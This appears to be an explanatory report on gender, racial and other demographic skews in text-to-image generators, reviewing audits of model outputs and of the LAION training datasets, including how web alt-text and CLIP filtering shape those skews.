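The researchers then generated portraits for 146 jobs with Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL-E 2, including 210 portraits of laboratory technicians from each system. They assigned each portrait to the group of reference images it most resembled. Of all the job portraits, 40% fell into a single group, whose images came mostly from prompts for white men or for white people of unstated gender.

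To compare this with the workforce, they ranked the jobs by the share of American workers in each who are women, then divided the list into fifths. The table shows the percentage of portraits that fell into groups where "woman" was a leading term in the reference prompts.

| Jobs | Women in US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
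| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

These figures only approximate counts of women, because some of the groups also contain many images from "non-binary" prompts, but automatic captions showed a similar pattern. Among captions that mentioned a gender, 38% described women for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 20% for DALL-E 2, while women hold 47% of these jobs on average.

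The poor result for DALL-E 2 is surprising, because Bianchi and colleagues saw a range of skin tones and genders when they gave DALL-E job prompts, which they attributed to OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI may have handled the two teams' prompts differently. It had announced a technique for making the people in its images more diverse in July 2022, but Luccioni and colleagues could not tell whether OpenAI had applied it to their images.

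### Everyday activities

Jobs are an extreme case. For *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues wrote 3,217 prompts that mentioned no gender, covering 1,405 activities that American crowd workers had reported doing, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations. Typical prompts were "a person who is brushing their teeth" and "a person working as a carpenter". Some versions replaced "a person" with "someone" or "a colleague".

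Five open models (two versions of Flux and three of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5) each produced 200 images per prompt. An AI model labelled the gender of each person from a cropped image, which reduced the influence of backgrounds such as kitchens or garages. The labelling model made one mistake on a test set of 229 photographs. The researchers then discarded images that showed nobody of recognizable gender or showed both men and women, leaving 2.29 million images.

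| Kind of prompt | Themes with the most women | Themes with the fewest women |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Baby care 88%, crafts 85% | Car maintenance 8%, football 2% |
| Objects | Underwear and swimwear 83%, jewellery 77% | Vehicles 26%, metal objects 21% |
| Occupations | Nursing 96%, veterinary work 90% | Construction 1%, installers about 0% |

Prompts that only placed a person next to an object were the least skewed, typically producing about 40% women. Occupation prompts were the most skewed, and most produced almost only men. Images of household chores followed familiar gender stereotypes, with women in 68% of laundry images and 5% of images of outdoor work on the house. Women appeared in only 34% of images of ordinary work activities.

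Images with musical instruments showed mostly men, even for the flute and violin, which people tend to associate with women. Women appeared more often with those two than with the drums or guitar, so the models seem to combine older gender associations with a general tendency to draw men.

### Whether a skew can be accurate

A defender of these models could say that they show the world as it is. Women make up 4% of American construction workers, so an even split between men and women would misrepresent the trade, and a user who types "construction worker" probably expects a typical one.

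This defence makes a prediction that researchers can check: the share of women in the images should match their share of the job. Girrbach and colleagues had workforce figures for 365 of their occupations and recorded whether each model made the majority gender larger or smaller than it really is. They published the results as percentages of all 365 jobs. Recalculated for mostly male and mostly female jobs separately, they look like this:

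| Model | Mostly male jobs drawn as even more male | Mostly female jobs drawn as even more female |
|---|---|---|
| Flux | 86% | 61% |
| Flux-Schnell | 88% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% |

If a generator matched the workforce exactly, chance would push roughly half the jobs in each direction. The right-hand column is fairly close to that split, but in the left-hand column, the models add men to male-dominated jobs far too consistently for chance to explain. The table counts only the direction of each gap, so drawing a 98% male job as 100% male counts as much as a gap of 40 points.

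*Stable Bias* found a somewhat different kind of inaccuracy. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to matching the workforce at both ends of the ranking but showed too few women in between. In jobs where 68% of workers are women, its images showed almost no female majority. A model can thus exaggerate whatever majority exists or overrepresent men everywhere, and the older models mostly did the second.

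Gupta and Brown found an even larger excess of men. Across ten occupations that they class as historically female, 58% of the images from their four versions of Stable Diffusion showed men. In version 2.1's images, women were 22% of social workers, compared with 82% in the workforce, and 17% of teachers, compared with 74%. These numbers are hard to reconcile with *Stable Bias*, where women's share of version 2's images was within nine percentage points of their share of the workforce for the fifth of jobs with the highest proportion of women.

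The two studies used different jobs and prompts, but labelling errors may also help explain why their results differ. Gupta and Brown ran DeepFace with a setting that makes it return a gender even when it cannot find a face, so it may mislabel people in wide shots of a workplace. The other audits support their conclusion that the models draw too many men overall, but the size of the excess in mostly female jobs is much less certain.

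*BAFIS* (2026) tested several generators with German and English prompts and found no more gender skew than in German labour statistics. But it used figures for whole occupational sectors, so it could miss inaccuracies in individual jobs. A generator that drew every doctor as a man and every nurse as a woman might still match the overall gender split for healthcare.

Accuracy is therefore a reasonable defence of some defaults, but not of most of the skews these audits measured. The defence also depends on having a real-world figure to compare the images with, and only about one in nine prompts in the Girrbach study had a matching workforce figure. Nobody publishes statistics on who "worries about money", and it is unclear what an accurate face for a word like "thug" would be.

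Critics also object to skews that match real demographics. In a policy brief, *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Bianchi and colleagues cite psychological research finding that repeated exposure to stereotyped images, real or fake, makes social categories more rigid in people's minds, and that stereotypes predict discrimination. If so, a generator that matched the workforce's demographics exactly could still help preserve its imbalances. Counting generated images cannot confirm this effect on viewers. But showing equal numbers of men and women would hide a real shortage of women from anyone who took the pictures as information. Which error is worse depends on what the picture is for, and the model usually lacks that information.

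### Commercial models and the word "person"

Some prompts have an obvious benchmark. About half of all people are women, so about half the images for "a person" should show women, whether the goal is accuracy or equality. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* tested this in January 2026 on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, with 400 images per prompt from each model. The prompts contained only the words in the table and "photorealistic".

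| Prompt | Women, Gemini | Women, GPT |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| "an individual" | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| "a person" | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |

For most prompts, neither model came close to an even gender split, and they erred in opposite directions. Ghosh and Caliskan's earlier finding that "a person" means a man in Stable Diffusion 2.1 therefore does not hold for every current system. Roberto Balestri, who conducted the audit, suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a male bias in its training data. That would fit the results, but outsiders cannot check it. GPT's figure also jumped from 0.8% to 72.5% between two near-synonyms, so a single wording is a poor basis for judging a model.

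DeepFace classed 95.9% of Gemini's people and 96.9% of GPT's as white, and it classed no one in 1,600 Gemini images as Black or Asian. The people classed as white varied in skin type, however. On a six-step scale, 71% of Gemini's images for "a person" fell into the third and fourth steps, compared with about 6% of GPT's. Balestri thinks make-up on the many women in Gemini's images accounts for part of the difference.

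Progress on gender does not seem to carry over to race in open models either. *BiasIG* found that all but the oldest of its eight models were fairly balanced between the sexes but did poorly on racial diversity. Gupta and Brown disagree with *BiasIG* about the balance between the sexes, but they found that the share of white faces rose from 57% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 62% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

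Such audits matter partly because developers have disclosed little about their models' biases. Luccioni and colleagues complained in 2023 that model cards, the documents developers publish with their models, often described biases only in broad terms.

### Nationality, race and attractiveness

*Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 image generators, including GPT Image 2, Midjourney v8 and Google's Nano Banana Pro. Its main prompts did not mention attractiveness. They combined one of 14 racial or national groups with "female" or "male" and one of eight jobs, as in "a Nigerian female doctor", and asked for a full view of the face.

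The generators produced unusually attractive faces even though the prompts didn't ask for them. A group of 550 American adults rated the attractiveness of 1,374 generated and photographed faces on a scale from 1 to 7. For each of the 23 generators with enough rated images, they rated the generated faces higher than the photographs of real people, by between 0.34 and 2.06 points. Software trained to predict such ratings scored 37% of the faces from "female" prompts above the median professional fashion model.

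The extra attractiveness varied by race and nationality. Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces ranked lowest on all three automated measures, with Nigerian faces last each time. On the two main measures, white faces scored higher than Black and Nigerian faces in all 27 generators.

The software itself may be biased toward white faces, since one of its two main measures was trained only on Asian and white faces rated by people in China. To check this, Alvero and colleagues ran the same software on photographs of real people. The gap between white and Black faces on the two measures was 0.23 and 0.38 standard deviations in the photographs, compared with 0.61 and 0.74 in the generated images. A constant bias in the software would affect both sets equally, so it cannot explain the larger gap in the generated images. The software could still score synthetic faces differently from real ones, and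 its scores agreed only moderately with human ratings.

The same study provides some evidence that generated faces affect how viewers judge real people. In a simulated hiring task with 570 participants, those who saw especially attractive generated faces among the applicants advanced 72.5% of a fixed set of real candidates to interview, while those who saw only ordinary photographs advanced 77.4% of the same set. The experiment tested attractiveness, not stereotypes, and the researchers picked the generated faces for their high ratings, so typical output may have less effect.

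### Objects made for someone

Stereotypes can also appear in images without people. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 8,000 generated images of eight products, including cars, laptops, sofas and teddy bears. Each product had one neutral prompt, such as "car, one product only, no people", and nine that added an intended user, such as "car for women". Five models (GPT Image-1, Imagen 4, Flux.2 Pro, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion XL) made 20 images for each prompt. GPT-4o then recorded eight attributes of each image, such as the product's colour or the type of car, and a human checker agreed with 92% of a sample of 1,040 labels.

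The study's divergence score measures how much the added words change the product:

score(group) = average over attributes of JS(neutral images, images for the group)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose all 20 neutral laptops are silver, while the 20 laptops for women are half silver and half rose gold. The divergence for colour is then about 0.31. If all the laptops for women were rose gold, it would be 1.

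| Intended user | Average divergence from the neutral product |
|---|---|
| Middle-aged people | 0.222 |
| White people | 0.234 |
| Men | 0.266 |
| Asian people | 0.269 |
| Young adults | 0.270 |
| Black people | 0.284 |
| Latinx people | 0.291 |
| Women | 0.295 |
| Elderly people | 0.302 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that products generated from neutral prompts are, in effect, designed for middle-aged white people. The ranking is fairly consistent. "Middle-aged" has one of the two lowest scores, meaning the closest match to the neutral product, in all five models, and "white" does in three. The evidence for a male default is weaker. Flux's neutral products were closer to those for women (0.286) than to those for men (0.317).

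The differences are also smaller than the table suggests, because with only 20 images per prompt, chance alone produces a sizeable score. Stable Diffusion XL averaged 0.203 for "middle-aged", although none of its eight products changed by a statistically significant amount. Across all models and products, 75% of the changes were significant at the 1% level. Chance alone does not explain the ordering, because leaving out Stable Diffusion XL widens the range, which then runs from 0.227 for middle-aged people to 0.324 for the elderly.

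A low score shows that adding "for middle-aged" to the prompt changes little, which may be because the default already suits middle-aged people or because the model has only weak associations with the phrase. Shops sell many products labelled "for women" and some "for the elderly", but hardly any "for the middle-aged". In either case, the models generate different products for women and the elderly, as special cases, while middle-aged people get roughly the default.

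Some of those differences are reasonable responses to the request. GPT Image-1 put larger keys on laptops for the elderly, as a designer might. Imagen and Flux generated menstrual cups for "cup for women". The researchers call this the most extreme bias in the study, but it could also be a misreading of an ambiguous phrase.

Stereotyped products can also be defended as accurate, and Choi and colleagues accept part of that defence. They grant that men and women may really prefer different products, and say the harm lies in exaggerating the difference. They have no data on those preferences, so they cannot measure the exaggeration in general, but extreme cases are clear without it. All 20 of the laptops Flux generated for women were rose gold, and no plausible survey would find that all women prefer that colour.

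The researchers count 852 such cases, or 26.6%, in which all 20 images shared the same value. That percentage overstates the stereotyping. It matches a total of 3,200 combinations of model, product, prompt and attribute, which includes neutral prompts and attributes such as whether the background contains text. For instance, GPT Image-1 drew only sedans when the prompt for a car was neutral. The researchers later tried Nano Banana 2, a Google model from 2026, and it also made all 20 of its laptops for women rose gold, while its laptops from neutral prompts were silver.

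## What captioned web pictures say about people

Most of what researchers know about image generators' training data comes from two public datasets compiled by LAION, a German non-profit. LAION-400M (2021) has about 400 million captioned images, and LAION-5B (2022) has 5.85 billion. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, including LAION-2B-en, the subset of 2.3 billion images with English captions.

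LAION wanted an open counterpart to the private collection behind CLIP. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI built that collection by searching for image-text pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries and keeping at most 20,000 pairs per query, which limited how much any one subject could dominate. LAION has no such cap and takes whatever captioned pictures it finds on the web, then filters them automatically.

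### From web page to training pair

LAION-400M began with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Software searched the code of these pages for images with alt-text and saved each image's address with that text (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, *LAION-400M*, 2021).

Most web images drop out at this point because they have no alt-text. *Models All The Way Down*, by Buschek and Thorp, puts the share that have it below 40%. It also reports that a few sites supply many of LAION-5B's image-text pairs: 155 million come from Pinterest, 140 million from Shopify stores and 72 million from the slide-hosting site SlidePlayer. Alt-text can be very rare on social media. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) cites a count in which only 0.1% of 9.2 million tweets had any. Personal snapshots are therefore probably much scarcer in the corpus than pictures of products and the models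 who wear them.

The captions in LAION-5B are also spread unevenly across languages. Buschek and Thorp count 1.6 captions for every English speaker in the world and one for every 35 Swahili speakers. The software that sorted the captions by language made mistakes, such as labelling 34 million of them Luxembourgish, but such errors could hardly explain so wide a gap.

Alt-text exists so that screen-reading software can describe a picture to blind people. Search engines also read it, which gives website owners a commercial reason to write it. Shopify sellers often write theirs to rank higher in search results. One caption that Buschek and Thorp reproduce, "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear", names a product and a brand but doesn't mention a person.

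Pornography sites want search traffic, and ethnic labels are useful search terms. Someone who posts a photograph of a cousin's graduation has little reason to caption it "Latina". If most people omit ethnic labels but pornographers include them, pictures captioned "Latina" will be far more sexual than pictures of Latina women in general. This is an inference from the incentives, but it fits what the audits of LAION found.

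The software then dropped any pair with fewer than five characters of text or an image file smaller than 5 kilobytes. It also removed duplicates, which it recognized by their web address and alt-text. A stock photograph of a smiling nurse copied to a thousand web addresses can therefore appear in the dataset a thousand times. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that nearly 30% of the pairs in LAION-2B-en, about 700 million, are duplicates.

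### What the CLIP filter lets through

The main filter uses CLIP to check whether the text fits the picture. The software computes the cosine similarity of their embeddings:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a is the image's embedding and b is the text's. The result is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. LAION-400M kept pairs that scored at least 0.3, a threshold chosen after looking at examples. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) lowered the threshold for its larger corpus to 0.28 for English captions and 0.26 for all others. The filter still removed about 90% of the original 50 billion pairs.

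Buschek and Thorp found that raising the cut-off score by 0.01 would have removed 937 million image-text pairs, or 16% of LAION-5B.

The filter also brings CLIP's own associations into the new corpus. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe tested two captions for a portrait of the American astronaut Eileen Collins. CLIP scored a caption that called Collins an astronaut at 0.28 and one that described "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" at 0.31. LAION-400M's threshold would have removed the accurate caption and kept the sexist one.

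The second caption also mentions the smile and the orange suit, both of which are in the picture, so those details may have raised its CLIP score, rather than the word "housewife". A fairer test would change only that one word. The researchers also picked the example by hand, and they offer it as a sign of how easily such cases arise, not as a measure of how often they do.

Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide more systematic evidence in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*. They gave four versions of CLIP face photographs balanced by race and gender, and recorded which faces the models matched most closely to each of 374 words. For "terrorist", CLIP mostly retrieved Middle Eastern men. For "homemaker", an open version called OpenCLIP overwhelmingly retrieved Indian women. Since the photographs showed only faces, the associations had to come from the model.

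A filter with such associations should score the caption "terrorist" slightly higher when the man in the picture looks Middle Eastern. Because so many pairs score near the threshold, that small difference could determine whether many of them are kept. Nobody has measured how much of LAION's skew came from this filtering, though *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examines which groups the same kind of filter drops from DataComp, another web corpus.

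At this stage, Schuhmann and colleagues tried to filter illegal material out of LAION's datasets, but they only tagged pornography and other offensive content and left users to decide what to remove. The tags marked fewer than 1% of the images in LAION-400M and 3% of those in LAION-5B.

### "Desi", "Latina" and "Nun"

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe first doubted that low figure when they used LAION's search page. Queries such as "Asian", "Nigerian", "aunty" and "abuela" (Spanish for "grandmother") returned images from pornographic websites. But the page ranked results with CLIP, which might have been picking out a few unrepresentative images from a mostly harmless corpus.

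To get around this, they counted words. They took every caption in LAION-400M that contained "Desi" (a term for people from the Indian subcontinent), "Latina" or "Nun", then checked whether the caption or the image's web address contained any of seven terms: "porn", "hot", "adult", "xxxx", "sex", "rape" and a common obscenity. The last three columns of the table show how LAION's own flag had classified the matching images.

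| Word in caption | Captions | With a sexual term | Of those, flagged NSFW | Flagged "unsure" | Flagged "unlikely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 34.1% | 1.4% | 19.4% | 79.2% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% | 8.6% | 53.7% | 37.7% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% | 9.9% | 31.3% | 58.8% |

The word "hot" can appear in innocent captions, such as one about soup. Worse, a program that searches for strings of letters rather than whole words will find "hot" inside "photo", which many image addresses contain. The count therefore can't show that a third of the "Desi" pictures are pornographic or that the flag missed nearly all of them.

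The paper doesn't specify whether its searches matched only whole words or also fragments of longer ones. The search for the three main words probably required whole words, because "desi" is also the beginning of "design", which must appear far more than 34,516 times in 400 million captions. It is less clear how the check for sexual terms worked, but the researchers may well have accepted fragments, because web addresses run words together and a whole-word search for "porn" would miss many pornography sites.

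There is also no ordinary comparison word, such as "French" or "teacher", though "Nun" can partly serve as one. If harmless matches like "photo" are about equally common in all three groups, they make up at most 16.4% of each, the figure for "Nun". They would then not explain at least 18 points of the "Desi" figure and 12 points of the "Latina" figure.

A stricter test counts only captions that have a sexual term in the text or web address and an image that LAION's classifier flagged as NSFW. There were 918 of these among the "Latina" captions, or 2.4%, compared with an overall NSFW rate of under 1% in the corpus. The share of "Latina" images flagged as NSFW is at least that high, because the count leaves out flagged images without a listed term. The same minimum is 1.6% for "Nun" and 0.5% for "Desi". The corpus therefore links "Latina" and "Nun" with sexual images more often than it does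 the average caption. The evidence for "Desi" is weaker, since either the classifier missed many sexual images or the word search caught many harmless ones. Finding out which would require looking at a sample of the images.

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe also found the reverse problem, harmless pictures with obscene captions, which a filter that checks only images cannot catch.

### Words for sexual identities

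Words for sexual identities have a similar problem. In *SoUnD Framework* (2023), Díaz, Dev and colleagues at Google ran LAION-400M's captions through a program that assigns topics to text. Many identity terms were most strongly associated with sexual topics. "Transsexual", which the researchers describe as generally derogatory, was strongly linked to sexual terms and topics.

Like queer identities, "heterosexuality" had sexual associations, and its most frequent topic was "LGBT Porn". This suggests that the problem comes partly from when people name a sexual identity in a caption. Hardly anyone captions a wedding photograph "heterosexual couple", so a large share of the captions with such words come from pornography.

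Díaz and colleagues present this as a worked example of their auditing method, not a full audit, and give no error rates for the classifiers. Their most useful finding is that the obvious fix, removing the sexual content, could eliminate nearly half of all uses of some identity terms, leaving a model with far fewer examples of the people those terms describe. The overlap between identity terms and sexual content may also be a source of the sexualized images that Ungless and Ross got from prompts about some non-cisgender identities.

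### Hateful captions in the larger corpus

Some developers have argued that errors in web captions average out as a corpus grows. Birhane and colleagues tested a related idea in *Into the LAION's Den* by comparing captions from LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en. They sampled 3.2 million captions from the first and 12.8 million from the second, and used software to score each one as hateful, targeted at a person or group, or aggressive. They counted a caption if any of its three scores exceeded 0.5.

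Such captions made up 0.298% of the smaller corpus and 0.344% of the larger one, a relative increase of 15%, or about 46 more per 100,000. The researchers' headline figure of 12% is more conservative because it compares the top of the smaller corpus's margin of error with the bottom of the larger one's.

The samples are so large that chance cannot explain the difference. But the software labels a broad range of text as hateful. It gave a hatefulness score of 0.90 to a caption that was a political headline about taxes and illegal immigrants. If the software makes the same mistakes in both corpora, the comparison still holds, though the absolute rates are less reliable.

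The evidence that scale caused the increase is much weaker. The study compares only two corpora, and Birhane and colleagues point out that LAION also lowered the CLIP threshold from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger one. They suggest that the larger crawl may also have drawn more heavily on low-quality parts of the web. LAION-5B's files list the CLIP score of every pair, so anyone could recount using only pairs above 0.3 and see how much of the increase remains.

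The study also links hateful text to sexual images. In LAION-2B-en, 6.25% of the captions on images flagged as NSFW scored above 0.5 for hatefulness, compared with 0.24% of the captions on other images. But the flagged images are such a small part of the corpus that deleting all of them would probably leave more than half of the hateful captions in place. Some of the remaining captions describe sexual violence against women but are paired with inoffensive pictures.

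These differences may affect what models learn. In a companion experiment that the Mozilla Foundation (2023) describes, a model trained on the larger corpus was five times as likely to label Black men "criminal" as one trained on the smaller corpus.

### Counting the people in LAION-400M

Word searches don't show who is in the pictures, so Girrbach and colleagues labelled the people in nearly all of LAION-400M for *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They used a copy made in September 2022, when 91% of the links still led to an image. A detection program drew boxes around 277 million people. The researchers discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high because gender is hard to make out at that size, which left 200 million people in 108 million images.

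There were too many people to label by hand, so the researchers used AI models. For gender, three models labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. The researchers selected 100,000 boxes on which the models mostly agreed, trained a faster classifier on them and ran it on all the boxes. For race, they first looked for pictures whose captions contained words, such as country names, linked to one of seven groups, then kept those where all three models agreed on the group.

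The classifiers scored 97% for gender and 87% for race on held-out test pictures, but those pictures had passed the same agreement test, so they were probably easier than average. A check by two human annotators on 648 images is more informative. The classifier never labelled someone male whom the annotators called female, or the reverse. The disagreements were about people the annotators considered unclear or groups they considered mixed. On race, the classifier agreed with the annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.64 versus 0.65), so here too the categories themselves limit accuracy.

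Men made up 42% of the 200 million people and women 35%, with the rest mixed or unclear. White people made up about 28%, four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. More than half had no clear race label, so white people were a majority of those with one.

Girrbach and colleagues say the surplus of men explains why CLIP treats men as the default gender. The surplus may contribute, but it seems too small to be the whole explanation. Women are about 45% of the people with a clear gender, but generators often draw far fewer women for ordinary activities and almost none for some jobs. The total for the whole corpus is little guide to how often men and women appear with a particular word, such as "engineer" or "plumber". Girrbach and colleagues go on to use counts of which people appear with which words to predict the gender skew in trained models.

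### Crime words and other associations

Their clearest example of such a link concerns crime. The researchers searched the alt-text for 63 words such as "thief", "terrorist", "fraud" and "suspect", and compared the people in the matching pictures with those in the corpus as a whole:

change = (group's share in pictures with crime words / group's share in the corpus) − 1

A value of 0 means that the group appears exactly as often as expected, and +100% means twice as often.

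| Group | Change with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern people | +206% |
| Black people | +51% |
| Southeast Asian people | +20% |
| Latino people | +19% |
| South Asian people | +13% |
| White people | −22% |
| East Asian people | −22% |

Middle Eastern people appeared with crime words about three times as often as expected from their share of the corpus. Men make up somewhat more than half of the people with a clear gender, so a 57% increase brings their share to over 80%.

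These figures don't measure how often captions accuse the people pictured. A photograph with "corruption" in its caption may show the prosecutor, and one with "terrorist" may show a victim or a soldier. The list also includes "battery", which can mean an assault or a phone part. News photographs probably account for many of the matches, and news coverage of the Middle East focuses heavily on war and terrorism. A training program gets the word and the face together without any of this context.

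The classifier that assigned the race labels learned from pictures found through their captions, so it may have picked up on clothing or surroundings as well as faces. If it was more likely to label a man as Middle Eastern because the photograph showed a desert or a rifle, the link with crime words would look stronger than it is. The human check makes a large error less likely, but it covered only 648 images across all the groups, too few to rule one out.

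Captions for men were also more negative overall. Of the captions with any emotional tone, 33% were negative for pictures of men, 21% for pictures of women, and 40% for pictures of Middle Eastern people. The lower figure for women doesn't mean that the captions treat them better, because the scoring method adds up the positive and negative words in a caption, so "beautiful girl in tiny bikini" would probably count as positive.

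To look beyond crime, Girrbach and colleagues had an AI model describe every person and used software to find recurring topics in the descriptions. They scored the link between a group and a topic by its pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [P(group and topic) / (P(group) × P(topic))]

The PMI score is positive when a group and a topic occur together more often than they would by chance. For Middle Eastern men, the highest-scoring topics included Islam, weapons and the military. Those for white women included beauty pageants, pregnancy and flowers, and those for Black men included basketball and "assault/injury". A topic with a high score is distinctive of a group but may still be rare, so the high score for weapons doesn't mean that most pictures of Middle Eastern men show them.

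### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

LAION tried to exclude illegal images but missed some. In December 2023, Thiel reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material (*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). The study mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse material, so the researchers did not have to view it (Stanford Internet Observatory, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*).

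The study found 1,008 such links. LAION withdrew the corpus on 19 December 2023 and checked it against longer lists from child-protection organizations. LAION (2024) removed 2,236 links in all, many of them probably dead, and released a cleaned corpus, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. One version omits about 1% of the original pairs, and the other omits about 3%, including most of the images that LAION's classifier labels as sexual. Both are subsets of the old corpus with the same alt-text, so the clean-up did little about stereotypes in the remaining captions.

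### Closed corpora and machine-written captions

LAION's direct influence on commercial generators is only partly known. According to Buschek and Thorp, Midjourney trained partly on LAION-5B, and Schuhmann and colleagues report that an early version of Google's Imagen used part of LAION-400M. For most current commercial models, outsiders cannot count the people in the training pictures or search the captions. Any corpus built from web pages and alt-text probably has some of the same skews, but a developer may have filtered or rebalanced its data in ways outsiders cannot see.

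A California law that took effect in January 2026, AB 2013, requires developers to publish some information about their training data. The law firm Davis+Gilbert notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google posted documents by 1 January, with varying detail, while xAI sued the state's attorney general. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) describes OpenAI's document as a short summary. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) gives examples of what developers must list, including the sources of the data, the number of data points and whether they include personal information. The law won't settle the questions that the LAION audits raised, because these disclosures wouldn't show how many of the pictured engineers are women or what share of the "Latina" pictures are pornographic.

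*Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) replaces the alt-text of a subset of LAION's images with structured descriptions to teach generators to follow prompts more closely. Such captions could remove some of the worst associations. When Girrbach and colleagues had an AI model describe the people in LAION-400M, the descriptions contained few crime words and were positive in tone overall.

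New captions don't change the pictures, however. If a captioning model describes a pornographic image as "a woman with long dark hair" where the website had written "Latina", a generator trained on it learns to associate the image with "woman" instead of "Latina", and "woman" is much more common in prompts. Machine captions may also mention gender more consistently than alt-text does. If nearly every caption named the gender, a generator would have few examples of plain "engineer" to learn from, and its pictures for that prompt could become more or less balanced.

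## How associations in the data reach the picture

LAION's captions pair some kinds of people with certain words far more often than others, and generators trained on those captions produce skewed pictures. The data may not be the only cause, because a generator has several parts, and each could strengthen or weaken a skew in the data.

Most of the evidence is observational. Researchers count people in the training images and in the generated ones, then check how well the two agree. A smaller number of experiments change one thing, such as the captions, the text encoder or the guidance scale, and hold the rest fixed. Only experiments can show directly that a particular part causes a skew.

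### Predicting the skew from the corpus

The largest comparison comes from *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, which uses gender labels for the people in nearly the whole corpus. The researchers took words for kinds of people from two published lists, one of 3,488 social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and one of 405 words on topics such as appearance and healthcare. Dropping words that were too rare in the captions left 2,261 from the first list and 356 from the second.

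They calculated two percentages for each word. For the data, they found every caption containing the word, kept the images that showed only women or only men, and took the share showing women. For the generator, they gave Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 prompts such as "A picture of a sailor". They aimed for 100 images per word that showed exactly one person of recognizable gender, and stopped after 500 attempts. They then fitted a straight line through the results:

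predicted share of women generated = a + b × share of women in the training images

The fit is measured by R², the fraction of the variation between words that the line accounts for:

R² = 1 − (variance of the line's errors / variance of the generated shares)

R² was 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4, so what a word appears with in the corpus strongly predicts whom the generator draws for it.

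R² measures how closely the points follow a line, whatever the line's slope or height, so this result does not mean that the data causes 64% of the bias. If the share of women in a generator's pictures were exactly 15 percentage points lower than in the training images for every word, R² would be a perfect 1, even though the generator itself had introduced that shift toward men.

The predictions for single words are also rough. With an R² of 0.64, the standard deviation of the errors is 60% of the standard deviation of the generated shares (the square root of 1 − 0.64 is 0.6). If the generated shares had a standard deviation of 30 points, a typical error would be about 18 points.

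A correlation between LAION and the generated images also doesn't show that LAION is the source of an association. Stable Diffusion's text encoder comes from OpenAI, which trained it on a private collection of web images. That collection probably links "nurse" with women too, so counts from LAION would partly predict the encoder's contribution even though LAION didn't cause it.

The unexplained 36% is equally hard to attribute. Some of it may come from the generator, but some must come from imperfect measurement, because the counts come from LAION-400M and Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a similar but different dataset. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three points, so that choice matters little.

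To avoid the mismatch between corpora, the researchers also tested CLIP models trained on LAION-400M itself. For each word, they measured how much closer its embedding was to photographs of women than to photographs of men. R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the photographs used, and was highest with photographs from LAION-400M. The fit was weaker for the shorter list of words, probably because that list contains more adjectives, which often describe things other than people.

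The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired these words with people who were not white, but generators have strong racial defaults too. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) used 4,614 captions from another web dataset as prompts, and Stable Diffusion tended to draw white men when the wording was neutral.

The regression doesn't cover sexualization either. The safety checker flagged only 36 of the images that Garcia and colleagues generated, though flags were more likely when the original picture included a woman. The earlier comparison of nudity in LAION with nudity in Stable Diffusion's images for 50 countries is consistent with that result, but controlled training runs with unsafe images are a better test of cause.

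### Whether the generator exaggerates the data

A high R² leaves open whether generated images are more skewed than the training images. Seshadri and colleagues measured this bias amplification for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, using the formula introduced earlier:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G and T are the percentages of women in the generated and training images.

In the engineer example, women make up 10% of the engineers generated but 25% of those in all the training images, a gap of 15 points. The gap disappears when the comparison is limited to training images whose captions state no gender, because women are also 10% of the engineers in those. The overall figure is higher because women are 40% of the engineers in images whose captions do state a gender. A prompt for "an engineer" is more like the captions that state no gender.

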